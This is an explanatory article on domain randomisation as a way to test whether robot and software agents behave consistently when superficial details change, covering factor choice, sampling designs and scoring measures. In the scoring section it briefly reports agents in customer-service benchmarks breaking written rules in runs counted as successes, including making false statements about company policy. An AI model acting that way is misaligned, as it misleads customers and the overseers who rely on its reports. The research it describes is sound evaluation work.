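# Domain randomisation as a robustness test for AI agents' behaviour

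## What domain randomisation is and how it became a test

Domain randomisation means randomly varying the properties of a simulated environment so that the same task appears in many versions. Robotics researchers took it up around 2016 and 2017 to train robots in simulation, because a robot that has practised under thousands of random colours, lights and camera angles is more likely to cope with those of a real room. The same variation can also be used to test a finished agent, whether it steers a robot arm or clicks through web pages. The tester changes details that ought not to matter and checks whether the agent still behaves the same way.

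### An arm, a camera and a red ball

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) uses a task in which a simulated robot arm must move its gripper to a red ball somewhere on a table. The simulator is the program that computes the arm's physics and draws the picture from a virtual camera. The agent is the neural network that controls the arm. Between six and seven times a second, it receives an observation, which is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels (some versions also get the angles of the arm's joints), and responds with an action, which shifts the gripper by up to 5 cm in each of three directions.

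The policy is the rule the agent uses to turn observations into actions. An episode is one attempt, which starts with the ball in a new spot and ends when the gripper comes within 10 cm of it or time runs out. In training, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the ball and nothing otherwise, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network to increase the expected reward. The picture's appearance matters because the network isn't given the ball's coordinates and has to work them out from the picture.

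### Training on many versions of one scene

A policy trained on simulated images learns from images that differ from real ones in many small ways. Roboticists call the mismatch between simulation and the real world, in both appearance and physics, the reality gap. One way to narrow it is to build a more realistic simulator. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, instead kept a crude simulator and varied the images it produced. They reasoned that with enough variability in training, the real world might look to the network like "just another variation".

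For every training image, they randomised the textures of the table, floor, background, robot and objects, the number and position of the lights, and the camera's position, aim and field of view. They also added up to ten stray objects and some image noise. They did not try to make the images realistic, and each texture was a flat random colour, a gradient or a checker pattern. Some ranges were narrow. The camera stayed inside a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm, and its aim varied by at most 0.1 radians, about six degrees, in each direction.

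This training produced an object detector, not a policy. The network takes one camera image and returns an object's position. On 480 webcam photographs of real objects on a table, the detectors were off by about 1.5 cm on average. Several of the best had started from random weights and trained without any real images. An ordinary motion planner then used the detectors' output to guide a real arm, which picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

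The team also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. With fewer than 1,000 different textures, the error on real images rose markedly. With stray objects on the real table, a detector trained on scenes without any was off by 7.2 cm, compared with 1.8 cm for the full method. Leaving out the image noise made almost no difference. In *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) later concluded more generally that random changes need not look realistic, as long as they vary the things that also vary in the real world.

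The closest forerunners that Tobin and colleagues name were Sadeghi and Levine (2016), who in *CAD2RL* trained a flying robot only on synthetic images of hallways. They then flew it, in simulation and in reality, only through places not used in training. They noted that evaluations in reinforcement learning (the learning from reward described above) tended to emphasise mastery over generalisation. That was a fair complaint at the time, and it explains much of what came next.

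### Changes of look and changes of physics

A simulator can vary the physics of a scene as well as its textures. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a policy to push a puck to a target with a robot arm while they varied 95 physical parameters, including the mass of each link of the arm (from a quarter to four times its default), the friction of the puck and the delay between actions. They drew masses and friction at the start of each episode and held them fixed throughout. The policy received none of these values, so it could only infer how slippery a puck was from how the puck had moved so far.

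On the real arm, a network with memory trained on random physics succeeded in 89 per cent of 28 trials. A memoryless network trained on the same random physics succeeded in 67 per cent of 12, and a memoryless network trained on fixed physics failed all 10. With so few trials, luck could explain the gap between the first two networks, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between the two memoryless ones.

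Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish visual randomisation from dynamics randomisation. Visual variation should not affect the agent's policy, whereas under dynamics randomisation the agent should learn to adjust its behaviour to reach its goal. A tester who confuses the two will mark the wrong thing as a failure. When Peng and colleagues stuck a packet of crisps to the underside of the puck, they counted how often the puck still reached the target (91 per cent of the time). Whether the arm made the same movements as before did not matter, since a puck that slides differently needs different pushes.

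The labels "visual" and "dynamics" are only a rough guide to whether a change affects what the agent should do. Rain on a road changes both the camera image and the tyres' grip. In a purely visual example from Mozifian and colleagues, the task is to reach a red goal, and recolouring the goal makes the image inconsistent with the reward.

### Notation and two kinds of test

Some notation helps distinguish such cases. Let s be the hidden state, which is everything about the situation that matters for the task, such as where the ball and gripper are and how slippery the table is. Let f be a factor that the tester varies, such as the colour of the wall. The agent receives only an observation o = q(s, f), where q is whatever turns a situation into an image or a text. The policy's response p(o) is either a single action or a probability distribution over actions. For an agent with memory, o is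 everything it has observed so far in the episode.

The scheme has close precedents. Mozifian and colleagues write q for the mapping from hidden state to observation and treat visual randomisation as an intervention on q. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (Rabinovitz, Grupen and Tamar, 2021) builds each observation from a relevant part and an irrelevant part, such as an object's pose and its texture. The most general version is the contextual Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses to organise the field. Such a process describes a family of environments indexed by a context that stays fixed within an episode and may set the look, the physics and the reward. In those terms, f is a part of the context that reaches the agent only through the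 observation.

A factor f is superficial for a task when, for any given s, the right action is the same at every value of f that the tester might draw. Mozifian and colleagues use a stricter condition, that a change must not affect the rewards or the consequences of actions. Any factor that meets this condition is superficial, but a factor that alters the rewards a little is also superficial if the best action stays the same.

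Under this definition, a factor is superficial only relative to a task, as the red goal shows. The range of f also matters, because some values can hide s altogether. Dimming a lamp doesn't change the right action, but in complete darkness no policy could find the ball from the picture, so a failure there isn't evidence about the agent. Tobin and colleagues faced a version of this problem because they estimated positions from a single uncalibrated camera. They kept the height of the simulated table fixed, which reduced the task to finding positions on a known surface.

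An invariance test changes a superficial factor and checks that behaviour stays the same. The tester holds s fixed, replaces f with another value f′, and compares p(q(s, f)) with p(q(s, f′)). A sensitivity test instead holds f fixed, replaces s with a state s′ in which a different action is right, and checks that the policy's response changes as it should. Neither test is much use alone. For example, a robot arm that moved left whatever the camera showed would pass every invariance test, but it would fail any sensitivity test because its response never changes.

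Both tests come from the testing of language software. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced a method called CheckList. Its invariance tests alter an input in a way that should not change the output, and its "directional expectation" tests alter it in a way that should move the output in a known direction. They tried the method on commercial services that rate the sentiment of a text. With the November 2019 version of Google's service, swapping one place name for another in tweets to airlines changed the rating in 20.8 per cent of cases, and adding an insult such as "You are lame." made the rating noticeably more positive in 34.6 per cent.

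Ribeiro and colleagues took the idea from metamorphic testing in software engineering, which checks how two outputs relate and so needs no list of correct answers. This is useful with agents because the tester only has to know that the right action did not change between two versions of a scene, which is often much easier than knowing what the right action is. Others have since applied the approach to agents that plan ahead (*Beyond Value*, 2022) and to large language models (*Test It Before You Trust It*, 2025).

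Exact sameness is a strict requirement for a policy that outputs probabilities, and Slaoui and colleagues offer a graded version. They divide the shift in action probabilities between two versions of a scene by the distance between the two images, and call the largest such ratio K. They prove that the agent's expected total reward in the two versions can differ by at most 2rK/(1 − γ)² times the largest image distance, where r is the largest possible reward in one step and γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, the formula rules nothing out unless K times that distance is below 0.01, meaning the action probabilities shift by less than one percentage point. For larger shifts, a tester can't use the formula to infer how much the reward changes, and so has to measure both the shift in action probabilities and the change in reward.

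### From shaping a policy to measuring one

During training, the algorithm searches for the policy with the highest average reward across all the random versions of the environment, and each version has some effect on the network's weights. In a test, the weights are frozen, so the random draws are used to measure the policy and it can no longer learn from them. Kirk and colleagues call this the zero-shot setting, which excludes any further training in the test environments and any data from them. The policy can still use memory. The puck-pushing network adapted to each puck with its weights fixed, because its input included its record of the episode so far.

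Testing agents on fresh versions of an environment was slow to become normal. Much of reinforcement learning was developed on Atari games, which have fixed levels and almost no randomness, so an agent can fit itself to one sequence of events, as Risi and Togelius (2019) point out in *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation*. Kirk and colleagues also criticise work that scores a policy on exactly the environment it was trained in. In Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, the standard procedure is to train an agent on 200 levels and score it on the full range. Recent work also separates training from evaluation explicitly; *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), for example, defines a different distribution of contexts for each.

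An agent trained with randomisation may still need a robustness test, for at least two reasons. Its policy can earn a high average reward and still do badly in particular versions of the environment. Randomised training also does not always teach a network to ignore what varies. Rabinovitz and colleagues showed that with one popular training objective, which rewards a network for telling scenes apart, the network learns to encode the random textures because they help it do so.

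Dai and colleagues trained agents for two robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, with and without randomised visuals, then tested them in altered scenes without further training. A Fetch agent trained on plain visuals, with the camera as its only input, reached every ball in its original training scene. It reached 47 per cent with most of the light switched off, and under 1 per cent with the camera moved by 20 cm. Randomised training, which never varied the camera, raised the figure to 89 per cent in dim light, but only to 9 per cent with the camera moved.

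Jaco agents trained on random colours and textures, again with only camera input, reached almost all the targets when the visuals were random but only 65 per cent in the simulator's plain default scene. Dai and colleagues had expected the plain scene to be one of the easy cases within the random range. They concluded that the agents had in some sense overfitted to the randomisation itself.

Anyone who runs or judges such a test therefore faces three questions. The first is which factors to vary, over what range, and how to compare the resulting behaviour. The second is what a pass shows, given that the Fetch agents withstood some changes and collapsed under another. The third is what useful information the randomisation may have removed, since the tester decides which factors are superficial and can be wrong. Suppose a tester randomly recolours everything in a factory scene, including the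 warning light. The agent then passes by ignoring a signal that should have stopped it.

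## Choosing what to vary and how to sample it

The tester starts by listing everything in the environment that could look different while the task stays the same. For a robot that acts on camera images and a written instruction, the list usually includes lighting, surface textures, background, camera position, clutter, sensor noise, the layout of objects and the wording of the instruction. A factor is superficial if the right action stays the same over its whole planned range, so the tester checks this for each one. Few factors pass without conditions, as the invented examples in this table illustrate.

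| Factor | The right action stays the same | The right action changes, or the agent can no longer work it out |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | A lamp dims by a third | The robot's job is to report whether the lamp is on |
| Texture | The table turns from oak to marble | "Take the wooden bowl", and the bowl turns to steel |
| Background | The far wall turns blue | A person appears in the doorway |
| Camera | The view shifts by 5 cm | The target drops out of view |
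| Clutter | A toy lies at the edge of the table | The toy blocks the arm's path |
| Sensor noise | The image becomes slightly grainy | Blur erases a label the robot has to read |
| Layout | An unrelated cup moves | The target moves |
| Wording | "Grab the cup" replaces "pick up the cup" | "The cup by the plate" becomes "the cup", and there are two cups |

Layout needs special care, because moving the target changes the movements needed to reach it. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) still included layout among the seven factors they varied in *LIBERO-Plus*, along with the arm's starting pose. Their test was based on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. They tested vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn images and an instruction into robot movements. Like Peng and colleagues with the puck, they scored each run by whether the robot completed the task, not by its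 movements.

### Tracing what a change affects

Mozifian and colleagues state their condition for a harmless change formally, using a notion of equivalence called bisimulation. Two situations are equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to situations that are also equivalent. They prove that a change is valid, meaning that it helps a trained policy generalise, if the altered environment is equivalent to the original. The condition suits a test equally well.

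A tester can sketch causes and effects to check whether a factor affects only appearance. A factor fails this check if it influences the reward or the physics by any route other than the agent's own observation and action, as friction does and wall colour doesn't. Software can vary both kinds of factor together. In RoboVerse's *Tutorial 12*, an undated guide to randomisation in a robot simulator, the first level of variation covers both the visual and the physical properties of materials, and the physical ones can include friction. A tester who wants to change only the look has to switch the physical part off.

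*Domain invariant Q-learning for model-free robust continuous control under visual distractions* (Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues, 2022) separates the relevant part of a scene from the irrelevant part, as Rabinovitz and colleagues do. Randomisation inside the simulator changes the irrelevant part and then renders a new image. This is usually safer than cropping, blurring or flipping a finished image (data augmentation), which can damage the relevant information too. For example, a photograph of a car still shows a car when flipped, but flipping a camera image can send a robot arm to the wrong side of the table.

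A change to the scene, such as moving the camera, can meet the formal condition but hide the target completely. Dupuis and colleagues therefore require that the image still contain everything the agent needs. In the benchmark they use, the Distracting Control Suite, the camera rotates at random, but the agent's body always stays in the picture.

### Borderline cases

Whether a camera move hides the target depends on the agent's other sensors. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's image with a black frame, three models that also had a camera on the robot's wrist still reached success rates of 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent. With both cameras black, success fell to almost zero. When they moved the main camera instead, one model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 56.4 per cent of the tasks with the wrist camera and 10.4 per cent without it. The same variant can therefore be a fair invariance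 test for one robot but leave another unable to see most of what it needs. If the agent can move its own camera, it should respond to a blocked view by looking around, so the variant is then a sensitivity test.

A factor can also become decisive when the instruction changes. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a robot faces several objects it could pick up and only the instruction identifies the right one. In one family of tasks, the objects all belong to one category but differ in attributes such as colour, size, shape or material. The benchmark's software can also change each object's surface at the start of an episode, for instance from ceramic to brushed metal. This is harmless if the instruction is "grasp the mug", but "lift the ceramic mug" would no longer describe the right object (both instructions are invented). The tester can avoid the problem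 by using the software to fix any material the instruction names.

Instructions that identify an object by its position cause a similar problem. When Fei and colleagues move a target, they preserve the relation that defines it, so "the black bowl next to the cookie box" stays next to the cookie box. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) restore such relations automatically in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*. If the task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate and a random draw puts the bowl far from the plate, an optimiser finds the smallest shift in the objects' coordinates that brings them close together. Random textures can cause a more serious problem by covering a sign of danger, as a later section discusses.

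### Checking the variants themselves

A sound plan can still produce bad variants, so the tester has to inspect the results. Human review is the simplest check. The reviewer looks at the default scene and the altered one at the resolution the agent receives, reads the instruction, and says what the robot should do in each. If the answers differ, or the reviewer can't tell, the tester discards the variant. GUI-Perturbed, a test for computer-using agents covered later, used this kind of manual review.

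For large collections, software can identify the objects that people need to check. Zhao, Li and colleagues selected 1,757 generated objects. They had two language models check each object's description independently and sent disagreements to human annotators. They also compared each object's size with a plausible range, because a robot can often grasp a mug of the wrong size and success rates alone would not reveal the error. Finally, they ran 100 trial grasps per object and set aside objects that the gripper could rarely hold.

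A tester can check whether a task is still physically possible by running a solver with access to the true state, which is an ordinary planner that reads the objects' coordinates directly instead of using the picture. Zhao, Li and colleagues use a planner of this kind to generate training demonstrations, and about 70 per cent of its attempts pass their automatic checks. Some of the other 30 per cent may be the planner's own failures, so a tester can't treat them all as impossible tasks. Replaying a recorded demonstration takes less work than running a solver. The RoboVerse tutorial replays a demonstration of closing a box while the scene changes around it, and leaves random object poses switched off so that the recording still fits. If the recorded movements stop working after a supposedly visual change, the change affected more than the scene's appearance.

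A solver of this kind would also succeed in total darkness, so it can't show whether the picture still contains enough information. A human baseline can, if people attempt the task, or just point to the target, using only the agent's observations. Another agent can serve the same purpose. On the camera variants of LIBERO-Plus, the 2024 model OpenVLA completed 0.8 per cent of the tasks, while *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 88.4 per cent for a new model. Most of those variants are therefore solvable with the new model's cameras, but not necessarily with OpenVLA's, because OpenVLA uses only the main camera.

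### Sampling designs

After choosing the factors, the tester has to decide which combinations to run. The table compares the options for a hypothetical test with ten factors, each with a default value and one alternative.

| Design | Versions of each case | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 11 | Which single change causes trouble | Trouble that needs two changes at once |
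| Matched pairs | 2 per change | Cases whose outcome differs with and without the change | Effects of changes outside the chosen pairs |
| Full grid | 1,024 | Every combination of the chosen values | Values between or beyond the chosen ones |
| Joint random draws | Any number | Average performance and common combinations | Rare combinations |
| Worst-case search | Any number | Failures that random draws seldom reach | How often failures occur in ordinary use |

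Varying one factor at a time takes little compute and gives results that are easy to interpret. Most of LIBERO-Plus works this way. The benchmark contains 10,030 variants, between 1,076 and 1,601 for each factor, and *DIVA* (2026) describes a protocol that runs each variant once. One run per variant is enough to estimate an average for each factor, but not to tell whether a model fails a particular variant every time or was unlucky once.

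It also can't show how changes combine. If each of two changes cuts success by the same proportion whether or not the other is present, then s₁₁ = s₁₀ × s₀₁ / s₀₀, where s₀₀ is the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ are the rates with only one of them, and s₁₁ is the rate with both. In an invented example with 95 per cent success by default, 80 per cent in dim light and 76 per cent with a shifted camera, the formula gives 64 per cent for both changes together.

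Fei and colleagues measured how far s₁₁ departs from this prediction using a covariance that is negative exactly when s₁₁ is lower than predicted. They ran OpenVLA-OFT under six kinds of change, alone and in pairs, with 2,000 trials for each setting. The covariance was consistently negative, so testing one factor at a time would have made this model look more robust to combined changes than it was. Testing every pair in the ten-factor example takes 56 versions of each case (the default, ten single changes and 45 pairs), which is often feasible when the full grid is not.

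Matched pairs are useful within any of these designs. If the altered runs use different object positions from the default runs, a drop in success could come from the positions. Zhao, Li and colleagues avoid this with a shared random seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws. This fixes the placement of objects and the configuration of the robot, so the tester can change just the lighting, the objects' surfaces or the table's material and attribute any difference to that change. Dupuis and colleagues pair single time steps instead of whole episodes, rendering the same hidden state twice at each step, once clean and once with distractions. They do this for training, but in a test it would avoid a problem with paired episodes, whose states diverge as soon as the agent acts differently in one of them.

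Paired tests can also keep the scene fixed and change the instruction. Zhao, Li and colleagues did this in 100 scenes with π0.5, a 2025 model. The robot reached the named object in 74 per cent of scenes under the original instruction and in 72 per cent when the instruction named a different visible object, so the model used the instruction to choose an object. With no instruction, it still reached for an object in every scene and lifted one in 64 per cent.

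Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT had seemed robust to rewording largely because it ignored the instructions. On one group of tasks, it did almost as well with a blank instruction as with the original, and its success rate fell to nearly zero when the instruction named a different object in the same scene. A test of wording therefore needs some pairs in which the new instruction asks for something different.

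### Ranges, redraws and seeds

A robustness result for a factor means little without the range over which the factor was varied. In the RoboVerse tutorial, the camera moves by up to 10 cm and turns by up to 5 degrees, which imitates small differences in how someone might mount it. In LIBERO-Plus, the camera can move back to twice its original distance or around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. If one model were tested on each range and both got the same "camera robustness" score, they would have shown very different abilities.

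Ranges that are too wide waste runs. Zhao, Chen and colleagues drew 25 scene parameters uniformly from the full ranges the simulator allowed, and looked for scenes in which a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. In 3,200 runs (four for each of 800 scenes), they found on average about 179 such scenes for π0.5, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST. The models failed in most of the scenes. Draws close to the default settings, by contrast, produced few failures in the two stronger models.

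Unrealistic variation can be fine in training, as the previous section described, but test results are supposed to apply to the conditions of use. If an office robot fails under purple strobe lighting, its owner learns little. Measured ranges, such as light readings from the building over a week, are probably the best choice where they exist. Testing a few values beyond those ranges then shows how much margin the agent has.

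The RoboVerse tutorial adds variation in stages. Level 0 is a fixed scene, level 1 varies the scene and its materials, level 2 also varies the brightness and colour of the lights, and level 3 also varies the camera. A drop in performance from level 2 to level 3 therefore shows the effect of camera changes when the scene, materials and lighting also vary. This effect may be larger than that of camera changes alone. If an agent already fails at level 0, it lacks basic competence at the task, and there is no need to test it at the higher levels yet.

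The tester also chooses when to redraw. Zhao, Li and colleagues redraw at every reset, so the look stays the same within each episode. The RoboVerse script redraws every 60 simulation steps by default, and in the Distracting Control Suite the colours drift at every step while a video plays in the background. One draw per episode suits things that stay constant in reality, such as a table's material, and makes failures easier to trace. Redrawing within an episode suits things that fluctuate in reality, such as sensor noise or passing clouds. If a table turns from wood to metal halfway through a task, an agent with memory might reasonably react to the change itself.

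Seeds make the sampling repeatable, provided each factor has its own. If all factors share one random generator, adding a new factor changes the values drawn for the others, so runs with and without it are no longer comparable. The RoboVerse script gives each factor a separate seed by adding a fixed number to a base seed, such as 1 for the box's material and 2 for the table's. But with base seeds 42 and 43, the table in the first run and the box in the second both get seed 44, so the two runs are not fully independent. Spacing the base seeds far apart avoids this.

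### Scenes from image editors and world models

Building variants in a simulator takes time, so some groups now generate them instead. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) used an image editor with written instructions to change an overhead camera image of a real scene. A video model then generated the robot's three other camera views to match. Another version of the video model served as a learned world model, which is a system that predicts the results of actions. It predicted what the cameras would show as the robot moved, and the policy acted on those predictions.

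To check the predictions, the team rebuilt the edited scenes as closely as they could on a real table. For their strongest policy, the model ranked the kinds of change by difficulty with few errors. Adding soft toys as clutter did the least harm, adding a coloured cloth did more, and changing the object to pick up did the most. The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, so the method was better at ranking changes than at estimating how often the robot would fail. The new-object condition also used a new instruction, so it tested generalisation rather than invariance.

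Other world models err in the opposite direction. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) found that its model's estimates of policy performance were too low for familiar actions and too high for unfamiliar ones. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) notes that video models predict too few failures that depend on contact, such as a slipping grip. Both errors are a problem for a robustness test, which deliberately puts the agent in unfamiliar conditions. Testers can measure the bias by running a policy from the same starting states on the physical robot and in the world model. *SC3-Eval* (2026) did this from 36 or 37 starting states for each version of a policy.

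An edit can accidentally change the task. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that recolouring a counter can leave the correct action unchanged, while changing a cup's shape may make the original grasp miss. It also warns that editing a video frame by frame can make the frames inconsistent. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (Chatterjee, Shrirao et al., 2026) studied image editors that generate a picture of the finished task for a robot to aim at. On one benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro Image and GPT Image 1.5, which lead general quality rankings, produced worse targets than much smaller models that the team had tuned for this purpose. On another benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro Image did best.

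An edited image can therefore look good and still show the wrong object or put it in the wrong place. The tester can compare the images before and after, and reject any edit that changed pixels outside the intended region. Shadows and reflections will cause some false alarms, which a reviewer can clear.

### The test loop

In outline, the whole procedure looks like this:

```
choose cases, factors, ranges and base_seed
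for each case:                        # goal, layout, physics
    for each repeat r:
        default[r] = run(policy, case, default look, seed r)
    for each draw d:
        f = sample(factors, seed from base_seed, case and d)
        if the task has changed or the target is hidden:
            log the rejection and go to the next draw
        for each repeat r:
            varied = run(policy, case, f, seed r)
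            log case, f, r, default[r], varied
re-run the failures with fresh seeds
```

Seed r controls the policy's randomness and any chance events in the simulator, so each varied run has a matching default run. The tester logs rejections because rejecting draws changes what the test covers. For instance, if the solver often fails on crowded tables, the accepted scenes will be less crowded than the tester intended.

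### When random draws are not enough

In the ten-factor example, 1,000 random draws with all values equally likely would include about 62 per cent of the 1,024 combinations, because each combination has a chance of (1 − 1/1,024)^1,000, or about 38 per cent, of never appearing. Any chosen pair of values from two different factors would appear around 250 times.

Rare conditions are much harder to catch. Suppose, again as an invented example, that glare on the lens and a second, similar-looking target each occur independently in 1 per cent of runs, and that the agent fails only when both are present. They occur together in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of runs. The chance that 1,000 runs include at least one such case is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000, or about 10 per cent, so the agent would pass the test about nine times out of ten. A 95 per cent chance of including one takes about 30,000 runs.

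If the tester already suspects these two conditions, they can make each occur independently in half the runs, so that both occur together in a quarter of them, and then weight the results to reflect how often the conditions really occur. Directed search, which uses the results so far to choose what to try next, is preferable when the dangerous combination is unknown, random draws would rarely reach it, and each run takes a lot of time or compute. If glare alone makes the agent hesitate or fail slightly more often, the search can try more runs with glare while varying the other conditions. If neither condition has any effect alone, a search based only on successes and failures does little better than chance.

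Zhao, Chen and colleagues compared random draws near the default settings with two kinds of search, giving each method 3,200 runs. One search, which only maximised failure, drew scenes in batches of eight, ran the robot four times in each scene, and shifted its next draws towards scenes with more failures. The other, called Q-DEG, also rewarded variety. It sorted scenes into the cells of a grid by the policy's internal activity at the start of a run, and rewarded failures in cells where it had previously found few failures.

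Searching only for failures tended to yield scenes clustered around a few bad configurations, while Q-DEG found more varied scenes for all three models and, for π0.5, more of them. On the scenes from each method held out for evaluation, π0.5 succeeded 77 per cent of the time with random draws, 55 per cent with the failure-only search and 38 per cent with Q-DEG, compared with 98 per cent on the default tasks. The weaker π0-FAST, however, succeeded less often on the random scenes (29 per cent) than on Q-DEG's (55 per cent).

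All three methods counted only scenes where the agent succeeded at least once in four runs, and the searches scored all other scenes zero. This rule excludes impossible scenes, and it suited the team's goal of collecting successful runs for further training. But it also excludes scenes that are possible but where the agent fails every time, which a safety tester would most want to see. A solver or a human baseline can distinguish these scenes from impossible ones.

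Testers also need to re-run the scenes that a search finds. A scene entered the collection only if the model had failed in it at least once in four runs, so its recorded success rate was at most 75 per cent. π0.5 later succeeded in 77 per cent of runs in the held-out scenes from random draws, which suggests that some of them had seemed hard only through bad luck. To estimate how often the agent would fail in ordinary use, the tester needs random draws from realistic conditions, because the failure rate in scenes chosen for being difficult does not measure this, even after re-running.

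## Measuring whether behaviour survived

The test loop produces a log in which every varied run has a matching default run. The tester then has to decide what to score in each run and how to tell a real difference from chance.

### What to score

Most benchmarks score task success, such as whether the gripper reached the ball or the customer's booking ended up correct. Success is easy to check, but two successful runs can still differ in ways that matter. Suppose an agent handles 100 refund requests in each of two versions of a web shop and completes 80 in both. In the default version, it always asks the customer to confirm before it pays out. With a new colour scheme, it skips that step in 20 of the 80 completed refunds, a change that the success rate doesn't show.

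Real agents often break rules in runs that count as successes. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline and shop customers under written rules. Between 27 and 78 per cent of the reported successes involved a violation, such as a false statement about the company's policy. The exact shares depend on the judge, which was GPT-5, one of the tested models, though the team also reviewed 131 cases by hand.

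The tester can catch this by scoring rule compliance separately from task success. *HarmonyGuard* (2025), a study of web agents, uses two indicators for each run i. Cᵢ is 1 if the agent completed the task, and Pᵢ is 1 if it complied with the policy. The average of Cᵢ is completion, the average of Pᵢ is compliance, and the average of Cᵢ × Pᵢ is completion under policy. In the refund example, completion stays at 80 per cent while completion under policy falls from 80 to 60 per cent.

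An agent's compliance rate means little without its completion rate, because an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, reports both. On tasks with at least one forbidden action or protected record, the agents passed all the prohibition checks in 91.2 per cent of 2,640 trials. Most of their failures on those tasks came from not doing the required work properly.

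A simple count of violations treats them all as equally serious. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with a perfect outcome score on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In 128 of 140 runs by a Claude model, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the protocol forbade. This is much less serious than deleting a customer's records. A tester who cares about harm can give each kind of violation a severity weight before the runs start and report severity separately from frequency, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues do in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). The weights depend on judgement, so the tester should publish them.

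The tester can also compare the actions themselves. If the software renders the same hidden state in two versions at each time step, the natural score is the share of steps at which the agent picks a different action. Paired episodes are harder to interpret because they diverge after the first difference. Many differences are also harmless, since a gripper can reach a ball from the left or the right. Unless the order of actions matters, as in a shutdown procedure, action differences are mainly useful for finding runs worth reading.

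### The measures

Suppose each of n cases has one default run and one altered run, and each run scores 1 or 0. A score of 1 could mean "completed the task" or "broke no rule". The default runs average s₀ and the altered runs average s₁. A case breaks if its score goes from 1 in the default run to 0 in the altered run, and heals if it goes from 0 to 1. The number of cases that break is b, and the number that heal is h.

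| Measure | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | s₁ = successes in altered runs / n | One bad condition can disappear in the average |
| Drop from baseline | s₀ − s₁, or the share kept, s₁ / s₀ | The two forms can rank agents differently |
| Worst factor value | The lowest mean success at any value of a factor | Luck alone makes some value look worst |
| Flip rate | (b + h) / n | Includes the agent's ordinary randomness |
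| Net change | (h − b) / n | Changes in opposite directions cancel |
| Share of spread across versions | V_across / (V_across + V_within) | Can be high when the versions barely differ, if the agent is very steady |
| Odds ratio | [s₁ / (1 − s₁)] / [s₀ / (1 − s₀)] | Says little about how many extra failures occur |

An average score can hide changes in behaviour. In a preliminary run for *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) compared models on seven dimensions of behaviour before and after a change. The overall score stayed the same, although two dimensions, self-interest and acceptance of oversight, had clearly shifted. A tester who varies seven factors should likewise report the result for each one as well as the average.

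The absolute and relative drops from baseline differ most when agents start from different levels. If one agent falls from 90 to 80 per cent and another from 20 to 10, both lose 10 points, but the first keeps 89 per cent of its successes and the second keeps half. It is best to report s₀ and s₁ themselves. Ratios are also undefined when the baseline count is zero, which is common for serious violations. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios*, a medical paper, lists current recommendations for such cases, including reporting only the absolute difference.

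The agent's success rate at the worst factor value matters for safety because the agent may have to work under that condition all day. But the lowest observed rate tends to understate the true rate at that value, because it was selected for being low. Results from scenes picked out by a search are biased in the same way, and fresh runs remove the bias in both cases. If an agent's true success rate is 90 per cent on each of ten textures and the tester runs 100 episodes on each, the lowest of the ten observed rates will be about 85 per cent on average.

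Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 90 per cent success means odds of 9 to 1. If success falls to 80 per cent, the odds fall to 4 to 1, and the odds ratio (the new odds divided by the old) is 0.44. A fall from 99 to 98 per cent gives almost the same ratio, 0.49, although it adds only one failure per hundred runs instead of ten. Readers can also easily misread 0.44 as meaning that the agent succeeds 44 per cent as often, when the true figure is 89 per cent. Odds ratios are still common, partly because logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the effects of several factors at once, produces them. The UK AI Security Institute used them in a study described in a later section.

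### Changes that cancel

Here is an invented test with 400 pairs, in which 40 cases break and 40 heal.

| | Altered run succeeds | Altered run fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Default run succeeds** | 280 | 40 |
| **Default run fails** | 40 | 40 |

The success rate is 320 out of 400, or 80 per cent, in both versions. The net change is (40 − 40) / 400 = 0, while the flip rate is (40 + 40) / 400 = 20 per cent. Comparing only the success rates would miss that one case in five came out differently.

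The standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that flipped. If the change has no overall effect on success, a flipped pair is as likely to have broken as to have healed, so the flips behave like tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is

z = (h − b) / √(h + b)

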